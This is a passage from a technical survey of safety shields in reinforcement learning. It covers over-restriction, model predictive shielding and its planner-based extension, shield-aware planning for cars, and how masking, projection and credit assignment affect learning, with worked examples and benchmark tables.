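The first half of the proof still works. Whatever the agent proposes, the system stays in C and therefore stays safe, so

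best return under the shield ≤ best return of a safe policy

The second half now fails for some policies. A safe policy that would leave C proposes an action that the shield replaces, and it no longer earns its original return. Only the policies that stay in C pass through unchanged. The full result is therefore

best return under the shield = best return of a policy that stays in C

Over-restriction is the gap between the best return under the shield and the best return of any safe policy. It is zero if some best safe policy stays in the shield's safe region C from the given starting point. A shield can therefore block many safe actions without reducing the achievable return, as long as it still allows one best safe policy. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that an overly restrictive safe region may prevent satisfactory performance, and they advise engineers to use the most permissive filter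 available.

The loss can also be the entire task reward. Suppose a robot 80 centimetres wide can reach its goal only through a corridor 1 metre wide, which leaves 10 centimetres on each side when the robot is centred. Its steering is never off by more than 5 centimetres, so the corridor is safe. But the verifier's model allows for errors of up to 12 centimetres, so the shield excludes the corridor. The only reward is 10 for reaching the goal. Without the shield, the robot could reach the goal ten steps after the corridor entrance, for a discounted return of about 6.0 from the entrance at γ = 0.95, whereas every policy earns 0 under the shield.

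If the model allowed for errors of 9 centimetres, the corridor would be open and the robot would lose no return. The extra 3 centimetres in the model make it lose everything. The share of safe states that a shield excludes therefore gives little information about the lost return, since the corridor might make up only 1% of the building.

The loss at a single step can be just as misleading. If the shield made the robot wait at the entrance for one step and then let it through, the delay would reduce the return by 5% of 6.0, or 0.3. But the shield blocks the robot at every step, and the losses add up:

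0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.95² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.0

More generally, if the best action the shield allows is always worth at most δ less than the best safe action, the total loss is at most δ / (1 − γ). For a far-sighted agent, whose γ is close to 1, this bound is useful only if δ is very small.

A safe region that starts too small can grow. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter and a policy together on a learned model of the environment. Their filter keeps the agent away from failures and from regions where the model is uncertain, so the safe region expands as the model improves. The theorem does not apply while the filter is still changing. The safe region may also not expand to include places like the corridor. If the model can learn about a place only from data gathered there, a filter that keeps the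 robot out also prevents the model from improving there.

### Tests in simulated driving

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. The agent drove a small car with two powered wheels. In the Goal task it had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task it had to drive quickly along a circle without crossing the wall around it.

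The agent observes 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task. According to Oh and colleagues, computing the safe region exactly becomes impractical beyond six continuous dimensions, so they trained a neural network to approximate it and a fallback policy that tries to avoid failure. They built two filters from these. The value-based filter uses the network to check whether a proposed action is safe and switches to the fallback policy if it isn't. The simulation-based filter, like model predictive shielding, simulates the fallback policy, here for up to 100 steps, and counts a near standstill as safe.

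The value-based filter targets the largest safe region, but its network makes errors. The simulation-based filter is sound, since a stationary car is safe in these tasks, but it can be too cautious wherever the fallback policy is not the best escape. Because neither filter is perfect, the experiments test whether the theorem's conclusion still roughly holds when its main condition doesn't.

Oh and colleagues trained the agents under both filters with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used deep learning algorithm. They compared these agents with unfiltered SAC and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep expected violations within a set limit. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

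The simulation-based filter had no violations in any run. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered agents reached final returns at least as high as plain SAC, while CPO was far behind and caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the simulation-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly higher returns than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped there because an untrained agent driving fast around the circle often hits the wall, so without a filter it wastes much of its experience on crashes.

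These results support the claim that a good filter need not hinder learning, but they don't measure how much return an agent gives up by following the rule. The plain SAC agent was in effect penalized for breaking the rule, because each violation ended the episode and the agent lost all the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps. Measuring the return given up would require an agent that can cross the wall and keep collecting reward. The tasks also leave little to gain from a violation, since the circle lies inside the wall and the shortest path to the goal often avoids every obstacle.

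The comparison of training time also leaves out the filter's own training. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, twenty times the number allowed for the Goal task. The reported violations cover only the training of the driving policy. This matters less if the same filter is then used for many tasks. For the value-based filter, the researchers also tried several safety thresholds and kept those with the best combination of high return and few violations.

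### A learned filter that is only nearly perfect

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, extend the approach to a humanoid robot with 29 joints, for which nobody has an exact safe region. FAITH, their method, trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot does its best to avoid harm from then on. A second network, the filter, adds a correction to each proposed action. It learns to minimise

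(size of the correction)² + λ × (predicted harm above the permitted level)

where a large λ gives priority to safety. The task policy trains through this filter with the ordinary task reward.

Zhang and colleagues use Oh and colleagues' theorem as a lemma about perfect filters and state that it "is not a guarantee for the deployed controller". The learned filter only approximates a perfect one because λ is finite, the safety critic discounts future harm, and both networks make errors. The filter also changes during training, although it stays fixed within each policy update.

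Their simplest test has a known solution, so it shows the separate losses unusually clearly. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units from it. Besides FAITH, Zhang and colleagues tested the exact best safe controller and several agents that trained through control barrier functions. One of these functions was exact, and the others came from a simplified model that ignores the acceleration limit, with a gain that sets how fast the point may approach the boundary.

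| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| Agent trained through the exact barrier | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| Agent trained through the simplified barrier, gain 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Agent trained through the simplified barrier, gain 3 | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact barrier, the agent came within 0.03 of the best safe return, consistent with the theorem. With the simplified barrier at a gain of 0.5, the same learning algorithm's return was 22 lower, so most of that loss is probably due to over-restriction. At a gain of 3, the simplified barrier failed to enforce the rule, and the agent left the safe zone in every run. Its return was 32 higher than the best safe controller's, so the rule reduces the best possible return in this task by at least 32. FAITH's return was about 1.3, or 0.6%, lower than the best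 safe controller's.

The evaluation covered 4,096 starting states, and in 350 of them failure was already unavoidable. Even with a safety rate of 100% on the remaining 3,746, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,250 at 95% confidence, while the theorem requires it to be exactly zero.

When Zhang and colleagues did not train the policy through the filter, its average return on the Circle task fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and its safety rate from 100% to 98.4%. They also trained a new policy through the finished filter, which they kept fixed. This setup is closer to the theorem's conditions, and the policy earned 18.5 with no violations. In this task, training through the filter evidently matters a great deal, as the work of Gros, Zanon and Bemporad suggests it should, but it makes little difference whether the filter is still changing during training.

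The simulated humanoid had to follow walking commands while keeping every part of its body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. Without a filter, it stayed out in 80.4% of 4,096 runs and had an average return of 2,428. With FAITH, it stayed out in 99.95% of runs and had an average return of 2,365, about 3% less. The robot always started at rest outside the area and could have stayed safe by standing still, so a perfect filter would have prevented the roughly two remaining violations. The unfiltered policy was trained without any safety terms, so it is a better baseline than the SAC policy of Oh and colleagues for measuring how much the rule itself reduces return. The 3% difference still combines that reduction with the effects of over-restriction and the learning losses of both policies.

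In a second task, a push at the start of each run threw the robot off balance, sometimes so hard that it may have been unable to avoid the area. The theorem does not cover such cases. FAITH's filter then favours the action with the least predicted harm, and in the runs where every method failed, the robot intruded less deeply on average with this filter than with any other method. Overall, the robot stayed out of the area in 85.5% of runs with FAITH's filter, compared with 21.5% without a filter, but its return fell from 123 to 80. The rule protects the person and does not forbid falling, so the robot often fell away from the area instead of keeping its balance. The simplified barrier in its strictest setting kept the robot out almost as often, in 84.5% of runs, with a return of 116.

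## What happens when the shield overrides the agent

With a perfect filter, the best achievable return is the same whichever safe action the filter substitutes, because an agent can learn what each replacement does and plan accordingly. Many agents haven't learned this because they trained without a shield or are still training. An override then interrupts their plan, and the choice of replacement matters a great deal.

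The warehouse robot's detour to the charger is worth about 5.0 at γ = 0.95. If a person crosses the robot's path and the shield stops it for two steps, the delivery comes at step twelve instead of ten and the plan is still worth −1 + 10 × 0.95¹², or about 4.4. If the shield stops the robot in front of an obstacle and the robot never gets past it, only the −1 for the detour remains, and the robot would have done better to skip the charger and get 0. The Q-value of the detour is calculated as if the robot will follow its own policy afterwards, but the shield can override that policy after the robot has already received the −1.

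A designer can limit this loss by finding better replacement actions, or by letting the agent foresee overrides and plan around them.

### A backup policy that brings the robot to rest

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduces model predictive shielding (MPS) for robots whose state has too many dimensions for a verifier to compute the safe region in advance. The shield checks only the state that the agent's action would lead to. That state is recoverable if the backup policy, simulated from there, brings the robot to a safe rest within N steps without passing through a forbidden state. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead of the agent.

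Bastani proves that a robot that starts safely at rest never enters a forbidden state. The shield executes the agent's action only after checking that the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, it executes the backup action, which moves the robot one step along a path that the simulation has already shown to be safe. The robot therefore always has a safe way to come to rest.

The backup policy has two parts. For a running robot, a recovery policy slows the robot until it stands upright, and an equilibrium policy then keeps it standing. With the equilibrium policy alone, only states of rest would be recoverable and the robot would never move. A better recovery policy makes more states recoverable, so the shield interferes less. Bastani suggests training the recovery policy by reinforcement learning too, starting from states the agent visits and rewarding the policy for reaching a safe state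 of rest.

The check takes at most N simulated steps per action, whereas the time needed to compute a safe region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can treat the state as unrecoverable. The method needs a known, deterministic model of the robot and accurate positions for all obstacles. Bastani requires the combined policy to be safe but accepts that it may be suboptimal.

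### The robot that never gets round the pillar

The shield returns control to the agent as soon as the agent's next action is safe again, even if the backup policy hasn't brought the robot to a complete stop. This works well if the agent then does something different, but it may repeat the behavior that triggered the override.

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time towards a goal with a reward of 10. The shortest safe route takes twelve moves, four straight up to a pillar and eight around it. The agent has learned to drive straight ahead. At the pillar it proposes another move forward, and the shield replaces it with braking. Braking leaves the robot in the same state, so a policy without randomness proposes the same move again and the shield replaces it again. The robot stays safely at the pillar forever and never reaches the goal.

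Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss with a quantity they call recovery regret:

RR = E[ b(s) × (V*(s) − Q*(s, π_backup(s))) ]

Here b(s) is 1 if the shield overrides the agent in state s and 0 otherwise. V*(s) is the best return available from s, and Q*(s, π_backup(s)) is the return from taking the backup action once and acting optimally afterwards. The average is over the states the shielded agent visits, with weight (1 − γ)γᵗ for step t.

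At γ = 0.95, the best return from the square in front of the pillar is 10 × 0.95⁸, or 6.63. Braking once delays the goal by a step and leaves 6.30, so a single override has a regret of only 0.33. But the robot is at the pillar from step 4 onwards, and those steps have a total weight of 0.95⁴, or 0.81, so recovery regret is about 0.27. Dividing this average by 1 − γ gives the lost return, 0.27 / 0.05 = 5.4. As with the blocked corridor, the small losses at each step add up to all the return the robot could have earned from the start.

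### A planner that looks for a way round

In dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS), Banerjee and colleagues keep Bastani's test of whether an action is safe but change the replacement. When the agent's action fails the test, a planner searches for the sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ that maximises

r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

among sequences that pass only through recoverable states. The shield executes the first action of the best sequence and then starts again from the new state. If the planner finds nothing, the ordinary backup policy takes over.

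The first n terms are rewards that the planner obtains by simulation. The last term is the agent's learned estimate of all later rewards, which lets the shield account for what happens beyond the planner's horizon. In an example by Banerjee and colleagues, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and both routes look equally good within that horizon. A puddle beyond it makes the right-hand route worse. The agent's Q-values already reflect the puddle, so the planner goes left.

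A poor estimate can send the robot the wrong way without making it unsafe, since the planner considers only recoverable states. During training, the agent also learns from the actions the planner chose, so it gets examples of driving round an obstacle. Plain MPS would only give it examples of braking.

Banerjee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples actions and explores the most promising branches further. Their planner looks five steps ahead and tries ten actions at each state it expands. With 100 expansions, it examines about 1,000 states, roughly 1% of the full tree.

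### What the bound explains

Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ as the planner looks further ahead. The central step limits the regret of a single replacement action a:

V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ 2Bγⁿ + ε

B is the largest error in the agent's Q-function among the states the robot can reach in n steps, and ε is the loss from an incomplete search, which disappears as the number of samples grows. The factor of 2 is there because the planner may overestimate the value at the end of its chosen plan by up to B and also underestimate the value at the end of the best plan by up to B. Both errors lie n steps in the future, so γⁿ discounts them.

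The limit on regret shrinks exponentially with planning depth, but short plans reduce it only slightly. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, γ⁵ is still 0.95, so looking five steps ahead lowers the limit from 2B to 1.9B. Halving it takes 69 steps, and a search that deep is infeasible if each step multiplies the number of possible plans by ten. The limit can therefore be small only if B is small, which means the agent's Q-function must already be accurate near the places where overrides happen.

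The behaviour of partly trained agents supports this reading. In one of the hardest tasks, Banerjee and colleagues found that early in training the planner got the robot through the first gate, but inaccurate Q-values then led the robot to approach the second gate, retreat and get stuck for a long time. Later in training, the same planner took the robot through both gates.

Search depth still mattered in the experiments. Agents with a one-step planner did clearly worse than those with a five-step planner. A nine-step planner learned faster than the five-step one but ended at the same performance. The theoretical limits for one and five steps differ by only 4%, which is too little to explain the gap between those agents. More likely, a deeper search gets the robot past the obstacle more often, which gives the agent the experience it needs to improve its Q-function.

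The proof also assumes that the planner is allowed to choose the best sequence of actions, because it compares the planner's choice with that sequence. V* therefore has to be the best return among plans that stay in recoverable states. The planner finds better replacement actions within those states but doesn't add to them, so any over-restriction remains. For example, if braking is the only backup policy, a car that must not stop on a wide railway crossing still can't cross it under DMPS.

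### Thirteen benchmarks

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles. The eight come from pairing four tasks with two kinds of robot, a "double integrator" that can accelerate in any direction and a "differential drive" robot with two powered wheels. In the hardest task, double-gates+, two thick circular walls rotate around the goal, and the robot has to pass through a small opening in each. The researchers trained every method with five random seeds. The table gives average results per test episode at the end of training.

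| Task | Return, MPS | Return, DMPS | Overrides, MPS | Overrides, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| double-gates+, double integrator | −0.9 | 13.0 | 239.8 | 24.2 |
| double-gates+, differential drive | 8.5 | 13.0 | 106.2 | 18.4 |
| moving obstacles, double integrator | −1.3 | 13.2 | 144.1 | 9.3 |
| moving obstacles, differential drive | 6.3 | 7.4 | 144.9 | 105.2 |
| single-gate, double integrator | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
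| obstacle (fixed, beside the route) | 8.6 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| obstacle2 (fixed, in the way) | −1.8 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| mount-car (fixed surroundings) | 85.1 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An episode of double-gates+ lasts at most 500 steps, so under MPS the shield replaced about half or more of the double integrator's actions. Most of these robots never got past the first wall, because the backup policy kept pushing them back out of the opening. In many runs the number of overrides rose during training. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploring less as it learned and keeping more strictly to the straight line towards the goal, where the walls blocked it.

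DMPS did not earn the most on every task. In mount-car, where a weak car has to climb a hill without falling off the other side, plain MPS earned slightly more. In obstacle2, DMPS was far better than MPS but well behind two methods without a shield. Constrained policy optimization earned 33.0 but broke the safety rule 0.9 times per episode. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight of a safety penalty during training, earned 34.1 but broke the rule 6.4 times per episode. On the tasks with moving obstacles, no unshielded method achieved a positive average return.

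The number of overrides is a poor measure of lost return. With moving obstacles, MPS made almost the same number of overrides for both kinds of robot, but the average return was −1.3 for one and 6.3 for the other. In the two tasks with a fixed obstacle, MPS made no overrides at the end of training and still earned much less than DMPS. The lower return there must come from what the agent had learned, so the overrides during training may have left it with a worse policy.

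Banerjee and colleagues report that DMPS has 76% fewer overrides than MPS. This matches their table, where the values for the eight tasks with moving obstacles average 21.3 for DMPS and 90.4 for MPS. But the paper's text gives the averages as 24.7 and 124.1, which would mean a cut of 80%.

The paper also reports 29% higher returns for DMPS than for MPS. Over all thirteen tasks, the average return is 21.25 for DMPS and 15.12 for MPS, so DMPS earned 41% more. The difference is 29% only as a share of DMPS's return, which means that MPS earned 29% less. On the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the averages are 11.9 and 7.25, a gain of 65%.

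None of these percentages is very informative, because the tasks have different reward scales and some returns are negative. Four tasks account for 93% of the total difference: the two with a fixed obstacle, and the double-integrator versions of moving obstacles and double-gates+. In the first fixed-obstacle task, MPS's return had a standard deviation of 47.9 across only five seeds. There is good evidence that a planner prevents some complete failures, but much weaker evidence for a general improvement of any particular size.

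### What the planner needs

DMPS needs a perfect deterministic model because the planner and the recoverability test both simulate the future. Banerjee and colleagues expect that the method can be extended to random environments, as others have done for plain MPS. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield that learns its model from data and checks whether the backup policy would succeed with high probability, so it can guarantee safety only up to a small total risk.

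Planning also took 0.4 seconds per override on average, or about ten seconds in an episode of double-gates+ with 24 overrides. A simulation can pause during planning, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 12 metres in 0.4 seconds. The code was unoptimised, single-threaded Python, so a faster version is possible. The search can also stop early and return the best plan found so far, or the shield can use the backup policy instead. A tight deadline would then reduce the return but not safety, as long as the backup action is ready in time.

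According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters either leave the agent's action alone or override it, by replacing it or projecting it onto the safe set. Most don't search for a good replacement.

Other methods find a better replacement in different ways. *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning* (2025) builds on gatekeeper, the filter that tests several moments for switching to the backup policy. Its planner generates several paths, adds a switch to the backup policy at different points along each one, and compares all the combinations for safety and cost. *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup policy together with the task policy, so an engineer doesn't have to design the backup policy by hand.

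*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (Pflueger and Everett, 2025) describes a shield that gets another action from the agent when the first one fails its test, so the replacement still comes from the agent's own policy. The shield accepts an action if a planner can find a way back to the previous state. This requires no list of forbidden states as long as failures are irreversible, because a robot that can return has not failed.

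The shield can be too restrictive. A robot that drops down a step it can't climb again may be safe, but the shield rejects the move because the robot can't return to its earlier state. The number of safe actions rejected depends on how close to that state the robot must get. In 300,000 simulated runs of up to ten steps, the shield never accepted an unsafe action, but it rejected safe ones 264,064 times when the robot had to return to within 0.075 units of its earlier state, and 27,974 times when the limit was 0.15.

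### When the learned values are out of date

A planner that relies on the agent's Q-function becomes unreliable when the world changes after training. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) tests this case in small grid worlds. Dyna-Q is a form of tabular Q-learning that uses both real steps and steps simulated with a model.

Their shield acts earlier than an ordinary one. It checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for several more steps, with N setting how far ahead it looks. If the policy would not stay safe, the shield copies the Q-values of all nearby states and updates the copy by simulating many moves with the shield switched on. A simulated move into a wall counts as whatever the shield would do instead, so the copied Q-values soon reflect which routes are open. The agent then uses the copy to choose its action, usually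 the one with the highest value but sometimes a random one, and the shield still checks that action before the agent executes it.

The agent first trained without a shield. In one test, the researchers then put a wall of four cells across the route it had learned. In the other, they closed a gate on the route until the third time step. The table shows the number of steps each method took, divided by the smallest number possible and averaged over several starting points.

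| Method | New wall | Gate that opens later |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that replaces unsafe moves with "stop" | never arrives | 1.000 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |
| Agent retrained in the changed world | 1.000 | 1.354 |

With the simple shield, the agent stops in front of the new wall and stays there, like the robot at the pillar. With N = 0, it moves but ends up in a loop, because the shield updates the values only in the agent's immediate surroundings and the old values beyond them still favour the route through the wall. With N = 1, the updated area is large enough for the agent to find the way round. The remaining few percent come from the random actions, which the researchers kept so that the agent would eventually escape any loop.

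The new wall makes B large in the DMPS bound, and because these agents used γ = 0.99, discounting barely reduces the error. Planning one step further ahead helped because it replaced the wrong values at the decisive spot with correct ones. How far a planner has to look ahead therefore depends on the size of the obstacle, which a formula in γ and n doesn't capture.

The gate reverses the ranking. Waiting happens to be the best plan there, so the shield that can only stop the agent gives a perfect result. Jin and colleagues point out that if the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the agent should take the long way round, but this shield would keep it waiting.

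They argue that their method finds the best safe route if the model is complete, the planner looks far enough ahead to cover every reachable state, and no obstacle moves. Moving obstacles are much harder to handle. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in each grid in these tests. A shield that has to keep the agent out of all of them leaves it little room to move. Computing time also grows. In the test with the new wall, it rose from an average of 1.15 seconds per step at N = 1 to 1.76 seconds at N = 2.

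### Planning around the override

A better replacement action helps only after the shield has interrupted the agent. The agent can often avoid the interruption if its planner accounts for when the shield will intervene. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) applies this idea to cars that share the road with human drivers.

Their shield protects against everything the other driver could do, while the car's planner estimates what the driver will probably do. This mismatch leads to unnecessary overrides. The planner chooses a path that is efficient if the other driver behaves as expected. When the driver does something unlikely, the shield brakes hard, and the car follows an inefficient path that the planner never evaluated.

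Hu and colleagues add to the planning problem the condition that, at every future step, the car executes the action the shield would return for the planned one. The planner then minimises the expected cost of the executed actions. This has the same structure as training in the filtered MDP, except that the planner predicts the shield's effects with a model instead of learning them from experience.

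Suppose that overtaking carries a penalty of 2 if the other driver stays in lane. There is a 10% chance that the driver drifts across, in which case the shield makes an emergency stop with a penalty of 40. Waiting for a better moment carries a penalty of 5. A planner that ignores the shield may predict a gentle swerve round the drifting car, with a penalty of 4. It calculates an expected penalty of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 and overtakes. With the shield in its model, the planner calculates 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 and waits. If the chance of drifting were only 5%, the expected penalty would be 3.9 and the planner would overtake. A planner that models the shield can still choose to overtake at the risk of an override when the expected benefit is large enough.

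Solving this problem exactly is impractical, because the planner has to account for how each future observation would change its beliefs about the driver. Hu and colleagues therefore limit the planner to a few contrasting scenarios, with at most 70 nodes in the planning tree, and simplify the shield's rule inside the planner. The real shield still checks every action, so errors in these approximations can make the car perform worse but can't make it unsafe.

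The researchers tested SHARP in simulation on overtaking and on an intersection, each with 50 recorded trajectories of human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Every planner used the same shield and the same method for predicting the driver. The main competitor also had a penalty for getting close to the other car, with a weight that the researchers had tuned. SHARP performed at least 16% better on average and triggered fewer overrides. Since the shield was the same, the whole difference came from better planning. The penalty was less effective because it also discouraged closeness that would never have led to an override.

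Recorded drivers can't react to the simulated car, so the researchers also ran 50 trials with a simulated driver who could. SHARP still did better, although its planner assumes that the driver ignores the car. Solving a planning problem on a laptop took an average of 60 milliseconds, well within the simulation's 200-millisecond time step. The method has trouble with several road users at once, because the number of combinations grows quickly. It also assumes that the car can observe its surroundings accurately.

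A planner can also gather information before it commits to a plan. In a simulated trial in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a car approached another vehicle along the centre of the road, which provoked a response and improved the car's prediction of the other driver's behaviour. The approach also took the car through an area where collisions were easier to avoid. In the same situation, planners that did not account for the value of this information, and had no hard shield to stop them, caused a collision.

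An engineer can't build the shield into the planner if a person is driving. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on assistance for racing drivers, draws on this kind of planning but applies it to the filter. The filter changes the driver's actions as little as possible and doesn't need a model of the driver's intentions.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) also moves the foresight into the filter. A conventional barrier filter makes the smallest correction needed at the moment, even if this leads to larger ones later. The new filter learns to estimate the cost of all future corrections and may make a small one early, while the agent's action is still safe. The safety condition remains strict. In tests from 100 new starting points in a fixed environment, the total cost of corrections was about 50% lower than with the conventional filter.

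This cost measures how far the filter departs from the agent's commands, not how much return the agent loses. If a robot's goal lies next to a wall, the robot may need many corrections to reach it, and a filter designed to avoid corrections could steer it away from the goal. The filter also sometimes changes safe actions, so it lacks the second property of a perfect filter, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent can match the best safe policy.

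## Learning with a shield in the loop

When a shield overrides an agent in training, the agent receives a reward for an action it didn't choose. What it learns from that reward depends on how the shield picks the replacement and on which action goes into the training data. With a perfect shield, the agent can in principle still achieve the best safe return, but a poor choice of replacement method or recorded action can leave it with a much worse policy than the best one the shield allows.

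### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose again that the car is 4 metres from the wall at speed 2, where accelerating is unsafe, braking is worth 3 and keeping the speed is worth 5. An untrained agent chooses each of the three actions a third of the time. A pre-shield masks the unsafe action by setting its probability to zero and scaling up the other two, so the agent tries each of them half of the time. A post-shield that replaces acceleration with braking makes the car brake two thirds of the time, so the agent keeps its speed, the better action, only one third of the time.

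Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a naive post-shield can slow exploration by overwriting the agent's actions. If the agent doesn't rank its actions, they suggest choosing a replacement similar to the one it picked.

Masking is simple when the agent has a handful of actions. A steering angle or a motor's thrust can take any value in a range, so there is no list to shorten, and many shields for such systems use projection. They execute the safe action closest to the agent's proposal:

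Φ(s, u) = the safe action a that minimises ‖a − u‖²

Here u is the proposal in state s. The closest safe action is unique if the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every point on the line between any two of its members. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) mentions other methods that sample only from within the safe set, much as masking samples only from a list of safe actions. Those methods often need a set with a simple shape, so that a computer can find its centre or edge quickly.

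### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate and the shield brakes instead. The agent can record that braking led to the reward that followed, but it also has to decide what to record about accelerating, which the car never did. Alshiekh and colleagues describe giving the proposal the same reward or giving it a punishment. A third option is to record nothing about it.

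| Recorded for the proposal | Learned value of accelerating |
|---|---|
| The reward that followed | 3, the same as braking |
| A punishment | Below 3, if the punishment is worse than the reward for braking |
| Nothing | Whatever the agent's estimate was before |

With the first option, the agent learns the filtered MDP, where an unsafe proposal can have as high a value as the best safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action.

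Koenighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. The agent then learns correct values for the safe actions, and these values stay correct if the designer later changes the shield's replacement actions. But if a Q-learning agent records nothing else, it may never correct its estimates for unsafe actions. Suppose its estimate for accelerating started at 10. The agent keeps proposing acceleration, the car keeps braking, and the agent earns 3 instead of 5 however long it trains. The overestimate also spreads to earlier states, because Q-learning values each state by the highest estimate among its actions. A designer can avoid this by leaving out unsafe actions when the algorithm takes the highest value, which amounts to masking them.

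Punishing the agent for unsafe proposals steers it away from them more directly, but the designer has to choose the size of the punishment. In the grid experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the punished agents settled on a worse path. If the agent proposes three ranked actions and all of them are unsafe, it can make four updates from one step, one for each proposal and one for the action executed.

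Policy-gradient algorithms need their training data recorded differently. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than average and lower the probability of the rest. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating with a probability of 0.6 and braking or keeping its speed with a probability of 0.2 each. The shield turns acceleration into braking, so the car brakes 80% of the time and the average value is 3.4. If the training data include only executed actions, the update makes braking less likely and keeping the speed more likely, but leaves accelerating as likely as before, even though proposals to accelerate cause three quarters of the braking. If the data include the proposals, the update lowers the probability of accelerating too.

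Gros, Zanon and Bemporad proved the general version for projection, as Markgraf and colleagues recount: the gradient estimate is unbiased if it combines the value of the executed action with the probability of the proposed one. The advice to credit the executed action is therefore right for the value estimate, but the policy update must still use the action the agent proposed.

### When different proposals have the same result

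Projection changes the agent's action as little as possible, but it creates its own problem, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing.

Suppose an action is a number between −1 and 1, and every value up to 0.2 is safe. An executed action a has a Q-value of 10 − 100a², so the best action is 0, which is safe and has a value of 10. The agent currently proposes 0.5, but the shield executes 0.2, which has a value of 6. If the agent tries 0.9, the shield still executes 0.2, so the value is still 6. Without the shield, the two proposals would have values of −15 and −71, and the difference would push the agent towards smaller actions. The shield removes that difference, so the agent gets no signal to move in either direction.

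The chain rule expresses the same thing. An algorithm that improves its proposal u by following the slope of the value needs

(slope of Q at the executed action) × (change in the executed action per unit change in u)

At the executed action of 0.2, the first factor is −40, which has the correct sign because a smaller action would be better. The second factor is 0 for every proposal above 0.2, so the product is also 0.

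In this one-dimensional case, aliasing is harmless if the best safe action lies on the boundary. If the value rose all the way to 0.9, the best safe action would be 0.2, and the shield would turn every proposal above 0.2 into that action. With two or more dimensions, aliasing can impede learning even when the best safe action is on the boundary. Suppose a drone has two motors and neither may exceed 0.2. The shield turns the proposal (0.5, 0.1) into (0.2, 0.1), and the agent can still learn how to set the second motor. But it turns (0.5, 0.9) into the corner (0.2, 0.2), and small changes to that proposal don't change the resulting action. If the best safe action is (0.2, −0.1), which is on the boundary, the agent gets no signal to move there from the corner. Markgraf and colleagues show a simulated example in which a policy gets stuck at such a corner.

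Random exploration helps if it varies the agent's actions widely enough. An agent that proposes 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, proposes a value below 0.2 about 16% of the time and discovers that smaller actions are better. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it proposes such a value only about once in 740 attempts. Agents usually explore less as they train, so one that still proposes unsafe actions late in training may keep proposing them.

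### Part of the environment or part of the policy

An engineer can build a projection into training in two ways. The first treats it as part of the environment, as in the filtered MDP. The agent proposes 0.5, and the world responds as it would to 0.2. The learning algorithm needs no changes. The second treats the projection as the last layer of the policy network. The agent's action is then 0.2, and the algorithm accounts for the projection when it calculates how that action depends on the network's parameters.

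Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal value function, so the best policy is equally good in either. The versions differ in how the agent learns, which the researchers compare for actor-critic algorithms. These algorithms train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic).

For some of these algorithms, the two versions do not differ. One example is advantage actor-critic (A2C), which uses a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only the value of states. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting parameters, every A2C update is identical in both versions, because the algorithm only raises or lowers the probability of whole proposals and does not use the slope of the projection.

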